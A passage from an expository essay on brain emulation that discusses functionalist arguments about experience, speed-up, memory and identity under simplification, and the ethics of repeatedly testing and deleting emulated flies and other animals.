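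The weakest point in Chalmers's argument is probably the claim that fading experience would leave a rational person mistaken. If engineers replace only sensory areas, the circuits that form judgements remain intact, so there is still somebody who could be wrong. Once they replace those circuits with something that merely produces the same words, there may be nobody left who believes anything. Chalmers accepts that a system with no experience at all might make false claims about experience, because in a sense nobody is there to be wrong. His argument therefore gives much stronger support for replacing part of the visual cortex with a distilled network than for replacing the circuits that reason.

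A defender of merging can answer that no practical network would be a table. A network small enough to run has to use regularities in the circuit it copies, so it may reproduce much of the circuit's structure. But it may also produce the same outputs through a different structure. The AI-written models of a simulated fish described earlier predicted new activity very accurately even though their internal connections were wrong. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) gives a further reason for caution, arguing that an integrated function such as consciousness constrains fine detail more than a function that divides into independent parts does.

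Real simplifications also introduce errors, so the organisation is never quite the same. Kanai and Ma handle this by assuming that small changes in organisation cause only small changes in experience:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

The constant L expresses how sensitive experience is to changes in organisation. If L were 2, a simplification that changed the organisation by 0.01 would change experience by at most 0.02, and a thousand such simplifications could change it by as much as 20. Nobody knows the value of L or how to measure differences in organisation or experience. Kanai and Ma also don't specify the level of detail at which to compare the original organisation with the simplified one.

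### A mind that runs faster

Functional organisation, as Chalmers defines it, specifies which state follows which but not how long each state lasts. This suggests that a mind running a thousand times faster would have the same experiences in a thousandth of the time, so a simulated year would take less than nine hours of real time.

The argument about switching circuits does not quite prove this, because a circuit running at a different speed would not work with the rest of the brain. Chalmers answers that surgeons could do the experiment with a version of the system slowed to normal speed. Then only the change of speed could alter the experience, and he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could.

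To have the same experiences as before, a sped-up emulation would need a virtual world sped up by the same amount. If a person emulated at a thousand times normal speed talked to someone in the ordinary world, a word that took one second to say would seem to last almost 17 minutes. At the same speed, a simulated fly in a robot body would wait 15 seconds of its own time for a movement that took 15 milliseconds.

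An uneven pace should not matter to a mind in such a world. Ye's simulation of a fly ran more slowly when the fly saw bright images, but it went through the same steps in the same order. An emulation couldn't detect a pause between two steps either, although Kanai and Ma say pausing raises questions about the continuity of the experience.

Engineers can also speed up a model by computing fewer states, but the faster model may then have less experience. Suppose a detailed fly model takes 10,000 steps to simulate a second, while a distilled model jumps from the beginning of the second to the end. If the fly's experience consists in what happens between those two moments, the distilled model leaves it out. It could simulate a thousand seconds in one real second without having a thousand seconds of experience.

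Running a thousand copies of a fly at normal speed would produce a thousand simulated seconds every second, as would running one fly a thousand times faster. Kanai and Ma would count the copies as separate instances, just as two similar brains are not one person. Each copy would live for one second in that time, while the fast fly would have nearly 17 minutes to learn and remember.

IIT again gives a different answer. Tononi and Koch say that whatever causal structure the computer has exists at the very fast timescale of its clock. On this view, any experience would belong to the hardware, so speeding up the simulated fly would not produce more fly experience.

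### Memory and identity

Even if an emulation is conscious, it may not be the individual whose brain provided the data. Chalmers imagines uploading Dave without harming him, which leaves BioDave, with the original brain, and DigiDave, on a computer. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his possessions and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

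Whether Dave survives a destructive scan depends on the theory of identity. Biological theories require the survival of his brain or body, so on these theories he does not survive. Psychological theories require continuity of memories and other mental states, which DigiDave could have. On closest-continuer theories, Dave survives as whatever later being is most closely related to him, so DigiDave could be Dave only if BioDave no longer exists. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before undergoing one.

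Simplification matters especially on psychological theories, because it can destroy memories while preserving behaviour that the whole species shares. Suppose a fly has learned to avoid odour A. Odours A and B each activate 225 of its 4,500 Kenyon cells, with no overlap, and each cell has a synapse onto a neuron that promotes approach. Every synapse started at strength 1, but shocks paired with odour A halved the strength of the 225 that A uses. To save storage, a modeller then gives all 4,500 synapses their average strength, 0.975.

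| | Drive towards odour A | Drive towards odour B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 225 | 225 |
| After training | 112.5 | 225 |
| After averaging | 219.4 | 219.4 |

Averaging leaves the total strength of the synapses unchanged, and the feeding reflex uses other neurons. But the fly no longer knows which odour came with shocks. The memory remains only as a 2.5% weaker attraction to every odour.

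The same averaging, applied throughout a human brain, might spare breathing, blinking and other inborn reflexes. It would probably erase the person's memory of names, faces, languages and life events, along with skills such as playing the piano. It would also erase learned fears and habits, and much of what friends would recognise as personality. The emulation might be conscious and recognisably human, but on a psychological theory of identity it would not be the original person.

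Less drastic changes can also damage memories. Linssen and Koene warn that if the software that traces neurons misses some synapses, the emulation may have amnesia or distorted memories. They also note that some brain models use only 8 bits of precision or even a single bit. With one bit per synapse, the fly's half-strength synapses would have to be set to either full strength or zero, so the fly would either forget the shocks or lose all its attraction to odour A through this pathway. Modellers also can't protect memories just by sparing one small region. BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* says that copying memories would mean copying the entire network of neurons and their interactions.

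A person emulated with fixed synapses would remember life before the scan but soon forget everything that happened afterwards.

### What animal tests can show

Experiments on small animals can answer many of the questions about memory. Researchers could emulate a fly trained to avoid an odour, then reduce the precision of the emulation's synapses step by step until it no longer avoided that odour. They could repeat the test by averaging larger and larger groups of synapses instead.

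We can learn much less about experience from these experiments. A fly can't report what it feels, and whether insects feel anything is disputed. Chalmers points out that we have no "consciousness meter", and that even a complete physical description of a mouse does not seem to show whether being a mouse feels like anything.

His fading argument doesn't apply directly to flies either, because it depends on someone who judges their own experience and would be wrong about that experience if it faded. A fly that makes no such judgements could lose its experience without being mistaken about anything. A functionalist would have to first establish the principle for humans and then extend it to flies.

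An emulated person could report being conscious, but a functionally exact emulation would do so whether or not it was. Chalmers still expects people to be convinced once they have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally.

Animal experiments can still help by testing whether a simplified model keeps the features that different theories link to experience, such as feedback loops or a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout the brain. Kanai and Ma propose disturbing the parts that might play such a role and measuring the effects on memory, control and other functions. A distilled network whose signals travel only forwards could pass all of a fly's behavioural tests but fail a test for feedback.

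## The moral standing of animals emulated for testing

To find out whether a simplified fly can still learn to avoid an odour, a modeller has to shock a simulated fly, test it a day later and delete it, then repeat the process with a version missing something else. This harms nobody if emulated flies feel nothing, but if they feel anything at all, it could cause suffering on a large scale, because a blind search repeats its tests so many times. The three-stage proposal raises the question of whether they feel anything early, because it starts with the most detailed models and then damages them to see what they can do without.

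### How many runs a search needs

Nobody has yet carried out such a search on an emulated animal, so any count rests on assumptions. The earlier example had 10,000 attempted changes, of which 1,000 succeeded. Suppose the modeller tests every version in the eight situations proposed for validating a fly, with 400 trials in each:

10,000 × 8 × 400 = 32,000,000 trials

Each trial starts a copy of the fly from a saved state and ends by deleting it. At least two of the situations, the approaching dark object and the odour paired with shocks, would frighten or hurt an animal that could feel. They account for 8 million trials. The shock test lasts longest, because the modeller checks the fly's memory a day later. Its 4 million trials add up to almost 11,000 years of simulated life, compared with about 53 years for the other seven tests combined, at a minute per trial.

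The modeller can run fewer trials by rejecting bad versions early. If 20 trials per situation are enough to reject each of the 9,000 failed changes, the search needs about 4.6 million trials. But detecting the very small errors discussed earlier would take almost 3 million trials of each version, or about 30 billion for a single behaviour.

### Sandberg's principle

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, began to think about this problem one evening when he turned off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria under his shoes, but a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

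*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy. Researchers should assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

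Evidence can override this assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg said that if the electrical activity inside the model looked nothing like the animal's, the model would probably not be close enough to worry about. The overactive odour circuit in Minnick's fly might be an example. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the model was not conscious, but Sandberg finds that case more worrying because the model would be getting closer to a real brain.

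He suggests several precautions:

- Give emulated animals virtual painkillers, by blocking the signals that would correspond to pain. These could work better than real drugs.
- Leave the pain systems out of the model altogether where the experiment allows it.
- Provide a good quality of life, which may require a more interesting virtual world.
- Consider whether an experiment that is too painful for a living animal is also too painful for its emulation, as Sandberg (2015) suggests in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*

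Deletion is harder to judge by analogy. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including the suffering it may involve and the permanent end of experience. In software, some of these reasons can apply without the others. A fly that the modeller restarts from a saved state loses only what happened since the save, so 32 million deletions may matter much less than 32 million deaths. But if a simulated fly suffers during a shock, restarting it doesn't undo that suffering. Deleting its memory of the shock only prevents it from suffering again when it remembers.

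### What flies and worms may feel

How much the principle requires of a fly modeller depends on what a living fly can feel. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Can Insects Feel Pain?* (2022), using eight criteria. Some concern anatomy, such as whether neurons that detect injury connect to brain regions that combine different kinds of information. Others concern behaviour, such as whether the animal will accept harm for a large enough reward. Adult flies met six of the eight, which the reviewers call strong evidence for pain. They found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, though many species have not been tested on all eight.

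Thang Khuong, Greg Neely and colleagues (2019) amputated one leg from each of their fruit flies and let the wound heal. Afterwards the flies tried to escape from mild heat that uninjured flies tolerated. The researchers traced this change to a loss of inhibition in the nerve cord, so the experiment shows that injury can make a fly more sensitive for a long time, but not that the fly's brain registers this as pain.

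The biologist Shelley Adamo is more sceptical. She points out that engineers can build robots that show many of the same behaviours, and argues that evolution may not have favoured using scarce neurons for feeling pain in such a small brain. In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers took a middle position in the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, which says there is "at least a realistic possibility" that insects have conscious experience.

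The evidence for worms is weaker. *C. elegans* withdraws from heat and harsh touch, but a simple reflex could explain that. In 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insects probably have experiences, because their brains combine information about the body and its surroundings into a single model that guides action. They saw no sign of this in the worm. A hungry worm, for example, wanders until it comes across food, whereas an insect can return to a place where it found food. The philosopher Kristin Andrews disagrees with this approach and proposes that researchers start by assuming that all animals, including nematodes, are conscious.

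These criteria are less informative about emulations. A model built from a fly's connectome would meet the anatomical criteria automatically, because it copies the wiring. The behavioural criteria count as evidence in a living fly partly because nobody designed the fly to meet them. A modeller who simplifies the emulation and keeps every change that preserves its response to shocks is selecting for the behaviour that is supposed to indicate pain. The simplified model could therefore still meet the behavioural criteria after losing whatever made that behaviour a sign of feeling.

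### The virtual flies of September 2026

Sandberg's critics can reply that present models aren't conscious, so there is nothing to protect. People made this argument in September 2026, when programmers connected the male fly's brain map to video games. The *Doom* program described earlier, which punishes the fly whenever the player is injured, comes closest to deliberately hurting the fly. Other programmers made the fly trade cryptocurrency or watch an endless feed of short videos.

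Some people found the digital fly disturbing. Mineault reports that one Reddit user suggested programmers were torturing it. Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly, that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", and that no fly was being tormented. Huxiu reports that participants in the craze also said the digital fly had no feelings.

Mineault is probably right about these demonstrations. The usual model has identical neurons and no hunger, and in most of the games the connectome contributed little to what the fly did. Sandberg also said in 2015 that he was not worried about any existing simulation. But these models are crude, and the three-stage proposal aims to replace them with a detailed, validated one. Each improvement that makes the emulation more useful as a reference model, such as adding hunger, modulators or realistic learning, also removes a reason to be confident that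 it feels nothing.

The blogger Matt Webb objected to the games on different grounds in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026). He considers the connectome unlikely to be sentient, but describes a "nagging feeling of wrongness" about the hundreds of demonstrations, which he attributes to a lack of respect. The map came from a living animal, and people who get used to treating it as a toy may treat a map of a cat's brain the same way. He also thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from the fly connectome. Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop, and he compares them with scientists' breeding and killing of countless flies for both serious and frivolous purposes. His argument is about the habits of the people running the models, so it would still apply if everyone agreed that the flies felt nothing.

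### Would caution stop useful work?

Some philosophers want to stop the work. Thomas Metzinger argues that the first conscious machines would probably have serious mental defects and would experience them. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reproduces a passage in which he compares building them to engineering infants with cognitive impairments for research. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes his fear of a "suffering explosion", in which people copy suffering software in huge numbers without being able to recognise or relieve its distress. Metzinger was writing about conscious machines in general, but his description fits a search for simplifications well, since the search produces thousands of slightly damaged brains.

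Sandberg's principle is much less restrictive. It gives an emulated fly only the protection that a living fly gets, and even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates, according to Ars Technica. Under current rules, the principle would therefore place almost no limits on fly modellers and would start to limit research only when modellers reached the mouse. A critic could reasonably object that this is too weak for flies, because if the rules for living insects are too lax, applying them to emulations will repeat the mistake millions of times.

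The principle may also be too strict in another way, because it doesn't distinguish a model that almost certainly feels nothing from one that very probably feels pain. An alternative is to multiply the harm of each trial by the chance that the model can feel it. This matters for the most attractive argument for emulated animals, that they could replace living ones. If 32 million emulated trials made experiments on 10,000 living flies unnecessary, there would be 3,200 trials for each fly spared. If a trial would be as bad for a conscious emulation as the experiment is for a conscious fly, the exchange reduces expected suffering only if the emulation is less than 1/3,200 as likely to be conscious as the fly. This requirement is easier to meet with fewer trials, so an emulation that researchers built once and used for a few hundred experiments a year could plainly be better than using animals.

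Emulations also can't replace animals in testing until they work. Sandberg pointed out in his 2013 talk that making an accurate virtual animal will probably require tests on real ones first. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses", he said, as Sloat reports in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*. For some purposes, making an emulation accurate also conflicts with sparing it pain. Someone testing a painkiller needs a mouse model that responds to pain like a mouse, so Sandberg's precaution of leaving out the pain system would make the model useless for that test.

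### Removing detail first

Simplifying a model before testing it might lower the moral risk. A modeller can record the detailed model's 3,200 trials once and reuse the recordings, so nearly all the runs in a search use simplified versions. If less detailed models are less likely to feel, making the largest cuts first would reduce the risk further, because simpler models would then go through most of the trials. It would be safer still to start with point neurons and add detail only where the model fails to reproduce the behaviour.

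This helps only if feeling depends on the missing detail, and the theories of consciousness discussed earlier disagree about what feeling depends on. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* argues that the physical features of a mind tend to matter much less than the algorithm it carries out. On that view, a point-neuron fly that processes a shock the same way as the detailed model deserves the same concern. The search would also tend to preserve this part of the algorithm, since any version that stopped avoiding the odour paired with the shock would fail its test. If Metzinger is right about defects, a partly simplified fly could be worse off than the original.

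Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* discusses a related problem with people, which is that the most accurate model for predicting what a person will do may be detailed enough to be a person itself. He proposes looking for a test that would never clear a program that was a person, even if it also failed to clear many harmless ones. A similar test for flies would clear a model only if the model certainly couldn't suffer. The three-rule script that grooms when dusty and eats on reaching food would presumably pass. Nobody knows how much could be added to the script before it should fail, so researchers can't yet use such a test to tell when an emulation has been simplified enough to be safe.

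Removing a particular capacity is more promising. Biologists already debate a version of this for living animals. *The 3Rs principles and genetic pain disenhancement* examines whether engineering laboratory animals to feel less pain is compatible with the "3Rs" of replacing animals, reducing their numbers and refining experiments to hurt them less. In software, the change is easy to make and reverse. A modeller testing only feeding and grooming can disconnect the neurons that detect injury without affecting the results. But the fly could still suffer in other ways, because the feeding tests need it to be hungry and the looming object is meant to alarm it.

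The modeller can also reduce the number of harmful trials, which helps whatever feeling depends on. If the modeller ran the shock test only once after every 100 successful changes, ten rounds of 400 trials would total 4,000 trials instead of 4 million. If the fly failed a round because of a single bad change, the modeller could find it by testing a version with half of the changes, then a quarter, and so on. Seven more rounds, or 2,800 trials, would be enough. However, the modeller might have to redo the changes that came after the bad one.

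### Consent

Hanson's scenario raised the same problem for people. In their 2008 exchange, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky called Hanson's corner-cutting "a completely unethical process". An economist, he wrote, should at least mention it when a corporate plan involves torture and murder. Engineers who try many shortcuts and check whether the emulated person stays sane will drive some copies insane. Hanson answered that he had been making a prediction and not an ethical claim. He added that he didn't find it obviously unethical to try shortcuts "on a willing em volunteer (or on yourself)". ("Em" is short for emulation.)

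Consent answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. An emulated engineer who understands and accepts the risk is in a different position from one who wakes up damaged without having been asked. However, research volunteers can normally withdraw, and a copy can't if a shortcut has left it confused or unable to communicate. Live Science calls it an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment knowing that a backup will replace it. Current rules on self-experimentation would forbid this.

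An emulated fly or mouse can't consent, so people who start with small animals can't use Hanson's answer. A fly probably has much less to lose than a person, but unlike an emulated person, it can't report that something is wrong.

Emulated animals are also unusually vulnerable to whoever runs them. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Sandberg's observation that anybody with access to the computer can erase or alter an emulation, or copy it without leaving a trace. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but a man who accepts the offer also gets a device that can change the child's personality or kill it. Accepting is fine if everyone in the man's world is reliably just, but wrong if people there enjoy cruelty. Chomanski concludes that whether people may create such vulnerable beings, animal or human, depends mainly on the institutions that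 restrain their owners. He favours several competing institutions over a single central authority. Ethics committees provide some of that restraint for laboratory mice by asking whether an experiment justifies the harm and the number of animals, but most countries don't require them to review experiments on living flies.
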